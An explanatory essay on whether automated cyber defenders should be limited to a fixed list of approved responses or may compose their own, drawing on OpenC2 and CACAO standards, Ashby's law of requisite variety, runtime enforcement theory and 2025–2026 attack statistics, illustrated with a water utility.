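# Closed Response Vocabularies and Open-Ended Threats in Automated Defence

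## What is a fixed list of responses, and what makes an attack new?

An automated cyber defender is software that watches a computer network and acts against intruders without waiting for a person to type each command. Its designers must decide how it may respond to an attack. They can give it a closed vocabulary, a fixed list of responses that people approved before deployment, or allow open composition, where the defender writes its own commands, procedures or code during the attack. Engineers can examine every response on a fixed list beforehand, but none of them may work against a particular attack. A defender that composes its own response may find one that works, but nobody will have checked it before it runs.

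Suppose a water utility puts an AI in charge of defending its network. The AI may take five actions: collect evidence from a computer, isolate a computer from the network, reset credentials such as passwords, block an outgoing address so that nothing inside the utility can contact it, and restore a computer from backup. These are lightly adapted from the action catalogue that *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) used to test language models on real incidents from the financial sector. Each is a primitive, a single listed action that can be used alone or as part of a longer response. These ordinary measures can accomplish a lot, but they all act on computers, accounts or network connections, and none acts directly on the utility's pumps and valves.

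### Missed attacks and unanswered attacks

Suppose an intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password during working hours, and nothing in the logs looks odd. The AI does not respond because it has not detected the intrusion. Adding more responses to its list would not help. The utility needs better sensors or better analysis of their data.

Now suppose the monitoring system clearly shows that somebody is sending false commands to the pumps and raising the pressure in a water main. The AI recognises the attack, but none of its five actions lowers the pressure. The list is at fault because the attack lies outside its coverage, meaning the set of attacks for which at least one available response leads to an acceptable outcome. The stolen password, by contrast, may lie well inside the coverage, since resetting the engineer's credentials would have locked the intruder out if anyone had known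 to do it.

The AI may also see the attack and have a suitable response available, but pick a different one or act too late. People easily mistake this for a list that is too short, and all of these failures look alike to the utility's customers. To find out whether the list was too short, an investigator has to ask whether any listed response would have worked if applied in time and to the right machine. If one would have, making the list longer is the wrong remedy.

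Engineers who write technical standards for automated response make the same distinction. In November 2019, the standards organisation OASIS published version 1.0 of OpenC2 (Open Command and Control), a language for cyber defence that specifies only how one machine commands another. OpenC2 assumes that somebody or something has already detected the event and decided to act, and that the action is warranted. Sensing, analysis and the selection of a course of action are outside its scope.

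### How much the defender may decide

"Fixed list" can mean two rather different things, depending on whether people list whole responses or only the pieces.

In the strictest arrangement, the utility lists whole responses, each a sequence of steps. The response to malicious software on an office computer might be to collect evidence, isolate the computer, reset the user's credentials and restore from backup. The AI chooses which sequence to run and fills in the name of the computer. If the utility has approved twenty sequences, the AI has twenty behaviours, apart from the choice of target, and a small group of engineers can read and argue about all of them.

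The utility can instead list only the five primitives and let the AI choose their order, repetition and targets. This is much less strict, because a response of ten steps with five choices at each step can take 5^10 = 9,765,625 forms, not counting the choice of target computers.

Most of those ten-step sequences arguably include steps that change nothing, such as isolating a computer that is already isolated. But even with one computer, one user account, one address to block, and each of the five actions used at most once, there are 325 possible responses: 5 of one step, 20 of two, 60 of three, 120 of four and 120 of five. The order of the steps matters. In half of the 120 sequences that use all five actions, the AI restores the computer before collecting the evidence, which can destroy what forensic investigators need, as Barbieri and colleagues point out.

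The number of possible actions also grows with the number of targets. If the utility has 100 computers, "isolate a computer" stands for 100 different actions, and an AI that carries out all 100 has shut down the network using only actions on the list. "Block an outgoing address" stands for about 4.3 billion actions, one for each address in the older version of the internet's addressing system (IPv4). A closed list of basic actions can therefore produce behaviours that are not on the list. Engineers who have approved five actions individually have not yet approved their combined effects, which are much harder to verify.

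A list of primitives is at least easy to enforce. Barbieri and colleagues had their software discard any proposed action outside the catalogue before it applied any other rule. But such a filter checks only the action's name, so it lets through a listed action that is wrong for the incident.

With open composition, the utility gives up the list altogether. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) trained a language model to recommend responses to human operators and placed "no restrictions on the form of a response action". The model may produce a single command, a compound procedure or any other description in words. One cannot usefully count its possible responses, because a text can always be longer, and a name filter has nothing to compare them with.

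### Playbooks, OpenC2 and CACAO

Security teams already work from playbooks, which are prepared sequences of responses to a type of incident, such as stolen credentials or malicious software. A playbook may be a document for people to follow or a file for a machine to execute. Hammar and colleagues describe playbooks as the standard form of support for people who handle incidents, but object that experts have to configure them by hand, which makes it difficult to keep them in step with new threats and with changes to the organisation's own systems. They also object that the steps are too generic for non-experts to carry out well. These criticisms call for some caution because Hammar and colleagues were proposing a replacement. However, the point about upkeep also has support from a leading playbook standard, according to which most shared playbooks will probably need some modification before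 they work in the organisation that receives them.

OpenC2 is the clearest existing case of a closed vocabulary. Each command consists of an action and a target, with optional details about timing or which device should carry it out. There are 20 actions, including "deny", "contain", "update" and "restore", and the specification states that the list "SHALL NOT be extended". Users may, however, add new kinds of target. OASIS kept both the 20 actions and the ban on extending them in its May 2024 draft of version 2.0.

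Most of the utility's five actions translate easily. Isolating a computer is "contain" applied to a device, and blocking an address is "deny" applied to a connection. Resetting a password is harder to translate because the core list of targets in version 1.0 includes files, devices, processes and several kinds of address, but no user accounts. The utility would probably have to define an account as a new target and apply "set", the action for changing a value or configuration.

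It is less clear how much the 20 actions rule out. "Contain" has a fairly definite meaning, but "remediate" means eliminating a vulnerability or point of attack by any method. OASIS also lets the sender omit which device should act, partly so that the sender can order an effect and leave the tactics to the recipient. The recipient may then be devising its own response freely, but an auditor who looked only at the messages would see a fixed list of 20 actions.

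OASIS also maintains a standard for whole playbooks, called CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations). *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, from November 2023, defines a playbook as a machine-readable workflow of steps. It distinguishes open vocabularies, to which implementers may add values, from closed ones, which they must use exactly as defined. The eight types of step form a closed vocabulary and include actions, calls to other playbooks, conditions, loops, and sets of steps that run in parallel. The types of command that an action step may contain form an open vocabulary, of which the standard defines twelve. Several of the twelve are containers for arbitrary scripts, and one is an instruction to a person, for instance to disconnect a machine and call whoever is on duty. A playbook can therefore contain nearly anything, even though its step types are fixed.

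Software that runs these playbooks can narrow the choice further. SOARCA's *Executable playbooks* describes an orchestrator, a program that reads a CACAO playbook and carries out its commands. Version 1.0 of SOARCA handles only actions, simple conditions, and the start and end of a playbook, so a playbook with loops or parallel branches would not run on it as written.

If the water utility's staff have read and approved thirty CACAO playbooks and the AI may run only those, the utility has a fixed list of whole responses, even though the language could express an unlimited number of others. If the AI may write a new CACAO playbook during an attack, the utility has open composition in a standard format. A purchaser can't tell which of these a product offers just from hearing that it "uses CACAO".

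### Three ways for an attack to be new

News reports call attacks new for many reasons, most of which have little bearing on the list of responses. Novelty also depends on who is looking. Hammar and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on data up to 2020 that has to deal with a software flaw discovered in 2021. The flaw is new to the model, although information about it has been published. From the system's logs alone, the model still makes a sensible proposal, which is to isolate the affected computer. When the researchers' system also retrieves the published information, the model proposes measures aimed at that flaw, which shortens the recovery. The researchers offer this as an illustration, not a measured result.

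That example is new in the most common sense, **a new flaw exploited in a familiar way**. An intruder gets into the utility through a weakness that nobody had reported, then takes over a computer, collects passwords and sends data out, as intruders usually do. The AI's responses act on what happens after the entry, so most of them work as well as before. But restoring a computer from backup also restores the flaw, so the intruder can return. The utility needs a repair from the software's manufacturer, and none of its five actions installs one. Any designer could have foreseen this ordinary gap in the list, and OpenC2's "update" would fill it, even when the repair itself is new. The computer may have to stay isolated until someone has written the repair.

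With **a new technique**, the intruder pursues a familiar aim by unfamiliar means. This matters to the defender when it defeats an assumption behind one of the responses. Blocking an outgoing address, for example, assumes that the utility can do without that address. If an intruder sends stolen data out through an online service the utility depends on, the AI can still block the service, but doing so may cause as much harm as the theft. Restoring from backup similarly assumes that the backup is clean. A new technique puts an attack outside the coverage only if it defeats every response, separately and in combination. An intruder who has got round the address block may still be stopped when the AI isolates the computer. Many new techniques, though not all, will therefore need no new response.

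An attack is most likely to need a new response when it causes a new kind of harm. People who draw up a list of responses start from the outcomes they want to prevent. If they had stolen data and locked computers in mind, the five actions are a reasonable list. If the harm is excessive pressure in a main, or the wrong dose of a chemical in the water, the list was written for a different problem. Isolating the computer that controls the pumps may cut off the intruder's commands but leave the pumps running at the last setting they received. The OASIS CACAO specification gives a similar example to explain why some steps have to run in parallel. In it, the response to an attack on industrial equipment is to release air, steam and water pressure at the same time, which the utility could not do with any combination of its five actions.

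The same example also limits the point. The CACAO specification mentions releasing pressure, and anything someone has thought of can go on a list. It counts as a new kind of harm only for a utility whose staff did not consider it. Whether the people who write a list will always miss some harms is a harder question, and the fact that one list of five was too short does not prove that they will.

### Active shields

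The idea of leaving defence to automatic systems also appears in early writing about nanotechnology. In that literature, automated defences against hostile nanomachines are called "active shields" and are usually credited to K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* appeared in 1986. One critic, writing in Nanotechnology Now (2004), called the concept "seemingly suicidal" but admitted to having had no viable alternative at first.

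Nick Bostrom had earlier asked in an e-mail discussion whether anybody knew of work on the feasibility of active shields. *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (Bostrom, 1997) quotes Anders Sandberg's reply. Sandberg remarked in passing that immune systems do a fairly good job against natural self-replicating threats, though they use a noticeable amount of energy. He therefore thought that active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

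## Must a finite list of responses leave some attacks uncovered?

A finite list of responses need not leave any attacks uncovered, even if attackers can invent attacks without limit, because a single response can defeat any number of attacks.

Each response on the water utility's list handles certain attacks. The list covers an attack if at least one response handles it, and the list is sufficient if it covers every attack.

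A list with one entry can cover infinitely many attacks. Isolating an office computer, for example, defeats every attack in which the intruder must keep sending instructions to that computer over the network, provided the utility can manage without the computer for a while. An intruder could write endlessly many programs for such an attack, and the AI would not need to tell them apart. But even an unlimited set of responses can leave an attack uncovered. If the AI can run any command on the office computers, but nothing on those computers can reach the pumps, it has infinitely many responses and still can't lower the pressure in a water main.

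A finite list of responses can cover infinitely many attacks only if at least one response defeats infinitely many of them. Whether any response does depends on the attacks and the utility.

### Ashby's table game

The best-known argument that the number of responses matters comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation and control in machines and living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a game in which D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator) can both see the same table. D chooses a row, then R sees that choice and chooses a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is the outcome R wanted.

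For the water utility, the rows are attacks, the columns are responses, and each cell describes the outcome for the utility. R always learns the row before moving, so the game models only coverage, not failures of detection.

One of Ashby's tables has five rows for the disturbances D can choose and four columns for R's responses. R can always get the outcome *a*, even though there are fewer responses than disturbances. Two columns would be enough, because one contains *a* in four rows and another contains it in the fifth. But two rows do not contain *b*, so R cannot get that outcome when D chooses either of them. Ashby makes a similar point in an exercise about a butler who does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Two of the guests drink sherry and the third drinks gin, so the butler needs only two bottles.

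Ashby thought that little could be said about such tables in general, since anything might be in the cells. He therefore set aside the tables that make R's game "too easy to be of interest" and kept only those in which no column contains the same outcome twice. His main example has nine disturbances and three responses (the capital letters are only labels for outcomes):

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
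|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | F | F | K |
| Row 2 | K | E | F |
| Row 3 | M | K | A |
| Row 4 | B | B | B |
| Row 5 | C | Q | C |
| Row 6 | H | H | M |
| Row 7 | J | D | D |
| Row 8 | A | P | J |
| Row 9 | L | N | H |

Suppose D eventually plays every row, and R tries to get as few different outcomes as possible. In row 1, R can choose γ and get K. Because γ contains K only once, R must change columns to get K again, and chooses α in row 2 and β in row 3. R has now used K in all three columns, so row 4 must produce a new outcome.

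The same reasoning applies to any table of this type. An outcome appears at most once in each column, so if there are *c* columns, it can appear in at most *c* rows. With *r* rows, R must therefore get at least *r/c* different outcomes, which here is 9/3 = 3.

R cannot reduce the outcomes to three in this table. No two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share an outcome, so R needs a different one for each, and the minimum is five: K for rows 1 to 3, B for row 4, C for row 5, H for rows 6 and 9, and J for rows 7 and 8. As Ashby pointed out in his proof, *r/c* is a lower limit for the most favourable case.

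Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. "Variety" is the number of different possibilities, or the logarithm of that number. With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Ashby's summary, "variety can destroy variety", means that R can lower that limit only by having more responses.

He also proved a version for disturbances that keep arriving over time. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of information. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the uncertainty about the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and let H_D(R) be the uncertainty about the response that remains when the disturbance is known. In place of the rule about repeated outcomes, Ashby assumed that for a known response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H_R(E)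 ≥ H_R(D). The joint uncertainty about D and R equals both H(D) + H_D(R) and H(R) + H_R(D). By the assumption, the second sum is at most H(R) + H_R(E), which in turn is never more than H(R) + H(E). Hence:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R)

The middle term is zero if the disturbance fully determines the response. If the AI varies its response to the same attack for no reason, part of the variety in its responses is wasted.

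These results follow from arithmetic. Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on the properties of matter, so no invention can overturn it, and a more intelligent AI would still be subject to it. But for the same reason, the law cannot show whether real attacks and responses form a table like his.

### One response against many attacks

Ashby's condition excludes tables in which one response defeats many attacks in the same way. If isolating a computer stops a hundred different malicious programs and leaves the utility equally well off each time, the column for "isolate" contains the same outcome a hundred times, which the condition does not allow. Using Ashby's law to show that a fixed list must fail therefore means assuming that responses do not generalise, which is the main point in dispute.

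Ashby extended the law to tables in which outcomes repeat within a column. If each outcome in a column appears *k* times, it can serve for *k* rows in each of *c* columns, so there are at least *r/(kc)* different outcomes. The logarithmic formula in his book subtracts "log V_R", although V_R is already a logarithm. This appears to be a slip, because his entropy version of the extension subtracts H(R) without taking another logarithm.

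The utility wants to know how many attacks end acceptably, which differs slightly from the number of distinct outcomes. The same counting gives a limit. Suppose *m* of the outcomes are acceptable, and each appears at most *k* times in any column. Each column contains at most *m·k* acceptable cells, and the whole table at most *c·m·k*. A covered attack needs at least one acceptable cell in its row, so **the list covers at most *c·m·k* attacks**.

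In Ashby's nine-row table, with one acceptable outcome, the three responses can cover at most 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 attacks. They cover three if the acceptable outcome is K, but only one if it is B, because all three then work against the same attack.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, ten responses and one acceptable outcome. If each response defeats only one attack (*k* = 1), the list covers at most ten attacks and leaves at least 990 uncovered. If each response can defeat 100 attacks (*k* = 100), the list could cover all 1,000, but only if each defeats 100 and no two defeat the same attack. If all ten defeat the same 100, 900 attacks remain uncovered and nine of the utility's responses add no coverage.

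This also affects how to count the responses. The utility's five actions can form 325 sequences even with a single computer, account and address, so *c* may be much larger than five. But many of these sequences probably work against the same attacks, and adding them to the table would raise the limit without increasing coverage.

The result also depends on how finely outcomes are described. If the utility sorts them only into acceptable and unacceptable, a column with 1,000 rows has just two possible entries, so at least one appears 500 times or more. Ashby's original condition then fails in every table with more than two attacks. Describing outcomes in great detail can restore it, for instance by recording which useless files each malicious program left on the isolated computer. All 1,000 outcomes are then different, so *k* = 1. But if the files don't matter to the utility, all 1,000 may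 be acceptable, so *m* = 1,000 and the limit for ten responses is 10,000. The law seriously restricts the list only when responses are narrow and few outcomes are acceptable.

### Buffers, and a bacterium with two actions

Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), object to a popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. They argue that this is not true in general, because some disturbances die away without the controller acting. They call this buffering and subtract a constant for it from the lower limit on the variety of outcomes.

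The water utility might have a storage tank that keeps the taps running for some hours when the pumps stop, and a mechanical relief valve that opens when the pressure in a main gets too high. Neither is on the AI's list, but the valve could deal with the false pump commands for which the AI has no response, no matter who sent them or how. In Ashby's table, the row for these commands would contain an acceptable outcome even if the AI did nothing.

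Heylighen and Joslyn's own example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. These are normally enough for it to find a favourable place in its complex environment.

The example is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because the bacterium repeats its two actions many times and its random movements take it along many different paths. If one counts paths as Ashby counts complete moves, its variety is much greater than two. The bacterium can also survive many failed attempts, whereas a utility that tried random valve settings until the pressure came down might burst a main first. But the example does support the narrower point that a short list of primitives is a poor guide to how many situations a defender can handle if it can repeat those primitives and observe the results.

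Despite their objection, Heylighen and Joslyn recommend as much internal variety as possible, since a system may meet an unlimited variety of disturbances. That advice is reasonable if extra variety has no drawbacks, but people must either check each response they add to an automated defender or accept that nobody has checked it.

### An attacker who knows the list

How D chooses a row has not mattered so far, because Ashby derived his minimum by assuming only that D plays every row at least once. But suppose the utility's list covers 990 of 1,000 attacks. If all the attacks occurred equally often, one in a hundred would get through, but an attacker who has seen the list can choose one of the ten uncovered attacks every time.

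The utility's risk then depends on the attack its AI can handle least well. The AI picks the best response on the list to each attack, and the attacker picks the attack that still leaves the utility with the worst outcome. Against such an attacker, a list that covers 99.9% of attacks is no better than one that covers 99%, unless the attacks it misses are harder to carry out.

An attack that the list doesn't cover will usually be harder to carry out than a covered one, or at least different. The attacker may need access to the pump controls or specialist knowledge of the plant. The utility can sometimes make the attack impossible, for instance by disconnecting the pumps from the office network, which may be a better use of effort than lengthening the list. It could also keep the list secret, but probably not for long. The 20 actions of OpenC2 are public, most sensible lists include isolation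 and blocking, and an intruder can provoke the AI with small attacks and watch how it responds.

The attacker may also choose an attack in which the AI's own response does the damage. If someone makes all 100 of the utility's computers look infected, an AI that isolates each one has shut down the network for the attacker. This happens because the AI has no reason to hold back, not because the list is missing an action.

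Under open composition, the AI can add a new response after it has seen the attack, so the number of responses agreed beforehand no longer limits coverage. But the AI has to find the right response in time, and that response has to consist of actions it can take.

### What a defender can achieve by stopping things

Ashby's argument concerns the number of responses, but computer scientists working on runtime enforcement have studied restrictions on the kind of response. In runtime enforcement, a monitor watches a program's actions one by one and intervenes when the program is about to break a policy. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, says that such a monitor should be sound, meaning that it always enforces the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a well-behaved program alone or at least changes nothing of substance.

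The simplest monitor can respond only by halting the program. This is called truncation because it cuts the sequence of actions short. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

He argues that halting a program can enforce a policy only if no later action can repair a violation. Suppose the program's actions so far are unacceptable but would become acceptable if it went on to do the right thing. The monitor cannot predict whether it will, and the program might stop at this point. The monitor must therefore halt the program before it reaches this point, even though the program might have put things right. A violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, because the monitor cannot wait forever before it intervenes. Policies that meet these conditions are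 safety properties.

"No command may set the pressure above the limit" is a safety property. A monitor between the utility's control computer and its pumps can stop the computer before an offending command goes through. "If the pressure gets too high, it must eventually come down" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. However long the pressure has been too high, it might still come down later, so there is no definite moment at which the policy fails, and halting the computer does nothing to bring the pressure down.

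A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider discusses a rule that nobody may be denied the use of a resource for more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor would have to stop time to prevent one. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it takes too many. Similarly, a rule that none of the utility's districts may go without water for more than six hours is a safety property, but an AI that can only stop things cannot enforce it once the pumps have failed.

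Adding more ways to halt things does not help. The AI could have a thousand separate actions like isolating a computer, disconnecting a building, blocking an address or shutting down a controller, and none would restore the water supply.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, gave the monitor more to do. They described it as an automaton, a machine that keeps track of the past through its current state and follows fixed rules for what to do next. Besides Schneider's truncation, they defined:

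- a **suppression automaton**, which can drop individual actions and let the program continue
- an **insertion automaton**, which can add actions of its own
- an **edit automaton**, which can do both.

For the water utility, suppression would mean dropping a command that raises the pressure but letting through a later command that opens a valve. Insertion would mean sending the pumps a command to slow down. An edit automaton could hold back a command to start a pump until the matching command to open the valve arrives, then release both. If the valve command never came, it could discard the pump command. In a similar example from Bauer and colleagues, the automaton lets a customer at a market take apples only together with the payment.

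These monitors can enforce more properties than truncation can, but not under all conditions. Bauer and colleagues first considered programs that may perform any actions in any order, and monitors that must pass every acceptable sequence through unchanged, one action at a time. Under these conditions, all three automata enforce only safety properties, just like truncation. Suppose the actions so far are unacceptable, but later actions could make the sequence acceptable. The monitor can't leave the actions as they are, because the program may stop there. It can't correct them either, because the program may have been about to do so itself, and the monitor would then have changed an acceptable sequence.

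The additional powers become useful when the monitor has some information about what the program can do. Suppose every program gives a stop signal before it ends. An insertion automaton can then let a program take a resource. If the stop signal arrives before the program returns the resource, the automaton can return it instead. A suppression automaton cannot do this because it cannot add the missing action.

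Another example by Bauer and colleagues shows how suppression can be useful. A published policy lets programs use a resource twice before releasing it, but the owner later wants to allow only one use. Truncation would stop the program at the second use, before it has released the resource. Suppression drops the second use and lets the release go ahead. In theory, an insertion automaton can enforce everything that a suppression automaton can, because it can add an acceptable ending and stop instead of dropping an action, but in practice such an ending may be very hard to compute.

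Later work by Ligatti and colleagues relaxed the requirement that acceptable actions pass through one at a time. Their monitor may hold actions back until the whole sequence is acceptable, then release it. As Khoury and Hallé (2018) summarise the result in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, a monitor that can hold back any action indefinitely can enforce all safety properties, some liveness properties, and some that are neither. The enforceable properties are essentially those for which an execution that goes on forever is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state.

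These ideas apply naturally to industrial controllers. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small computer that runs equipment such as pumps. It repeats a short cycle of reading sensors, calculating what to do and sending commands. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2020) models a network of PLCs in a water system, with malware inside them that can forge or drop commands. Each PLC has a separate monitor between it and the outside.

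Monitors that could only correct or suppress actions kept the controllers from doing anything wrong, but malware could still deadlock a controller and its monitor, so that neither could continue. Lanotte and colleagues then let the monitors insert the correct commands themselves to complete the cycle, and proved that malware could no longer cause a deadlock. This matters a great deal for a water utility, because a pump may fail to receive the commands it needs even when it receives no wrong ones.

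These monitors are closed designs whose rules engineers fix beforehand, and Lanotte and colleagues insist that nobody may reconfigure them while they are running. They can still respond to malware that nobody has seen before, because they compare the controller's behaviour with correct behaviour rather than trying to recognise the malware. A finite set of rules thus covers an unlimited number of programs. However, the proofs apply to a model in which malware does not alter sensor signals inside a controller. Lanotte and colleagues leave out such alterations because attackers can already alter the signals on the network or in the sensors. A monitor that receives a false pressure reading may insert exactly the wrong command.

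### Limited memory and limited control

Real monitors fall short of Ligatti's ideal in at least two ways. They have finite memory, and they control only part of what happens.

Suppose a policy accepts a series of valve commands, of any length, only when a confirmation follows. A monitor that holds back the commands until the confirmation arrives may have to store an unlimited number of them. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, therefore used a narrower class of policies. In each policy's state diagram, every loop must pass through at least one acceptable state, so the monitor never has to wait through endless repetitions. According to earlier work they cite, this is the largest class of regular properties that edit automata with finite memory can enforce. The class still includes many useful rules for controllers. They tested such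 monitors on a simulated water treatment plant with five pieces of malware.

Limited control is the more serious problem for the utility. Khoury and Hallé divide actions into four types according to what the monitor can do about them. Translated to the utility, they might look like this:

| Type of action | What the monitor can do | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Block or insert it | A pump command that passes through the monitor |
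| Suppressible | Block it, but not insert it | An order that needs an engineer's secret signing key |
| Insertable | Insert it, but not block it | An extra delay before the next command |
| Observable | Only watch it | Somebody turning a valve by hand |

Khoury and Hallé proved that giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces the set of policies it can enforce and may enlarge it. A monitor that can only watch can enforce only policies that no sequence of actions could violate. They also note that holding back an action is often unrealistic. A monitor cannot hold back an e-mail until it has seen the reply, because the reply comes only if the e-mail is sent. Similarly, the utility's monitor cannot observe how a pump reacts to a command without letting the command reach the pump.

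Most of this theory also assumes that doing nothing is acceptable. Bauer and colleagues state that, for all the policies that interest them, it is fine not to run the program. Khoury and Hallé show that if a monitor may suppress everything, with no limit on how much it may change, it can enforce every such policy by never letting the program do anything. Shutting down is then a universal response, which might be tolerable for an office computer, but a water utility that supplies no water has failed even if no intruder has touched it.

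For office computers, the utility's five actions include all the kinds of intervention discussed above. Isolating a computer cuts off all its network traffic, blocking an address suppresses some of it, and restoring from backup adds something new. For the pumps, the AI can cut off commands but cannot insert any.

Open composition would not close this gap by itself. An AI that writes its own code can still act only through the connections it has, so if none of them leads to the pumps, its code cannot slow them down. Once the utility provides such a connection, its engineers can put "reduce the pressure to a safe level" on the list, which closes the gap without composition. Composition can add coverage only where the AI already has the necessary control and the list leaves out a useful way to exercise it.

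## How many new attacks can be met with general responses?

General responses can probably meet most new attacks, at least on office networks. An attack can be new to everyone and still depend on a network connection, an account or a running computer. The water utility's AI can take any of these away without knowing how the attack works, so isolation and similar measures count as general responses. Published figures on real attacks support this estimate only indirectly, because they count flaws, techniques and points of entry rather than the times a defender needed an unlisted response. General responses are much less useful for the pumps, which the utility can't simply switch off.

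### Counting techniques and countermeasures

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, based on real incidents. It lists techniques, such as exploiting a flaw in a public-facing application, more specific sub-techniques, and mitigations, which are measures against them. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives these totals for version 20, from October 2026 (the last column is simple division):

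| Part of ATT&CK | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Techniques per mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (ordinary organisations' networks) | 227 | 479 | 44 | 5.2 |
| Mobile devices | 78 | 47 | 13 | 6.0 |
| Industrial control systems | 78 | 26 | 53 | 1.5 |

If every Enterprise technique has at least one mitigation, some mitigation must apply to at least six techniques, because 44 mitigations with five techniques each would cover only 220. The real overlap is probably greater, since one technique can have several mitigations.

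The catalogue also grows slowly. According to SCYTHE, a company that sells software for simulating attacks, the Enterprise part of version 19 had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. Version 20 has five more techniques and four more sub-techniques, but no new Enterprise mitigations. MITRE added mitigations for industrial control systems in the same release, though, which also covers attacks on American water utilities.

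The ratio for industrial systems may be low because measures for industrial equipment are more specialised, which would be bad for the water utility, or only because MITRE divided them more finely. According to its *Updates* (2019), MITRE treats Enterprise mitigations like categories, such as "Multi-factor Authentication", which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Splitting the 44 categories into individual measures would give a much larger number.

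Many mitigations are also precautions rather than responses. Multi-factor authentication, for example, has to be in place before the intruder tries the stolen password. The 44 mitigations therefore show that defensive measures generalise, but an automated defender could not use them as its list of responses.

MITRE's second catalogue, D3FEND, describes what defenders can do, including how to evict intruders and restore systems. *MITRE D3FEND framework*, a documentation page from the software company ServiceNow, gives a total of over 200 techniques in seven categories. MITRE is still expanding the catalogue. The change log in its *D3FEND Resources* lists several countermeasures for industrial systems added in December 2025, including operational process monitoring and the data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. A utility's list of responses copied from D3FEND a year earlier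 would not include them.

An entry in either catalogue does not prove that the measure works. D3FEND links attacks to countermeasures through the things they both act on, such as files, and its software can infer a link that nobody has tested. MITRE therefore calls the results of one of its matching tools "potential" countermeasures. A measure that generally works may still fail at a particular utility, for instance because the backup is too old or the isolation command doesn't reach an older machine.

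### New flaws, familiar intrusions

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 of them in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They could count only flaws that somebody had detected and disclosed. They think they missed some in devices at the edge of networks, such as routers, because most of these devices cannot run the usual monitoring software.

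Ninety flaws in a year can lead to many more than ninety intrusions, because attackers can use one flaw against many organisations. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 32% of the cases where investigators could identify the way in, and the three flaws that investigators met most often were all zero-days. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches up to October 2025, gives a similar figure of 31%.

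These percentages include both old and new flaws, so fewer than a third of the intrusions in either collection can have started with an unknown flaw. Verizon also looked at flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. Of the ones that attackers tried almost every day, 80% had been on public record since before 2024. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), the most common way in was a valid account without multi-factor authentication, which accounted for 43.9% of the incidents the security company handled. Exploited flaws accounted for 24.6%. The companies have different customers and classify incidents differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement, but none of them found that unknown flaws were behind most intrusions.

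The response depends more on what intruders do after getting in than on how they got in. One of Mandiant's three zero-days was in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software. At least four groups probably exploited it before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and six more did so afterwards. Once inside, they installed web shells (small programs for controlling a web server remotely) or other back doors and explored the network. Isolating the server would have cut them off from it even while the flaw was still secret.

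Mandiant's ranking of techniques shows the same pattern. The most frequent one, running commands through the system's own command line or scripting tools, appeared in 45.9% of investigations and had ranked first for five years. Three of the top ten had returned after several years' absence, so attackers seem to change their methods partly by going back to older ones.

Such rankings can hide novelty, however. A previously unseen exploit and a ten-year-old one both go into the catalogue under "Exploit Public-Facing Application", so these data cannot establish that, say, 95% of attacks are old. But the breadth of the categories matters less for choosing a response, because isolating the server works against both exploits.

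Specific repairs are slow even when they exist. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully repair a flaw on the government's list, and had fully repaired only 26% of such flaws. A general response may have to stay in place for that whole period. The utility could perhaps do without an office computer for 43 days, but it could hardly do without its billing system for that long.

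### What AI attackers have added

So far, AI seems to have let attackers combine known techniques faster and more independently, but has added few new ones. The most detailed evidence comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study extracted 13,873 observations of attackers' behaviour, and every one fitted an existing ATT&CK category.

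That result is weaker than it sounds, because Guru and colleagues had selected accounts with enough detail to place in ATT&CK, and nearly anything fits into broad categories. Verizon's report has a more informative finding, that 55 known examples of malware already used the typical technique seen in AI-assisted malware work. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. But Anthropic worked with Verizon on that part of the report, so this is not independent confirmation.

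Most of the attackers in Anthropic's data used AI for preparation. Sixty-nine percent used it to develop malware or other tools, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a network). Those few had some of the highest scores on Anthropic's own risk scale. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed.

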